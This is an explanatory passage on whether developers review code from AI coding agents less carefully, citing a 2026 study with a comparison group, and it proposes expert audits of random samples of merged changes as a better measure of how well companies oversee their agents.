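Public projects provide some evidence on whether people have become less careful. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 software projects before and after agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But the same happened among 228 developers in projects without agent activity, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development. Developers who worked with agents tested slightly more and wrote 77% longer descriptions of their changes.

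The comparison shows that agents in a project did not make its reviewers less careful than reviewers elsewhere. It cannot rule out a wider effect of AI, because people in the other projects may have used AI tools that left no public trace. Reviews took longer at the companies Chen and Stratton studied after those companies began using agents, so people do not always respond to more code by checking it faster.

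A company could test the two explanations by paying experts to fully review a random sample of merged changes. If the experts found no more serious mistakes per change than a year earlier, even though people had spent much less time on each, the work would really need less checking. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish figures on how well they oversee their agents' actions. Results from expert reviews of random samples would be more informative than the number of changes people approved.
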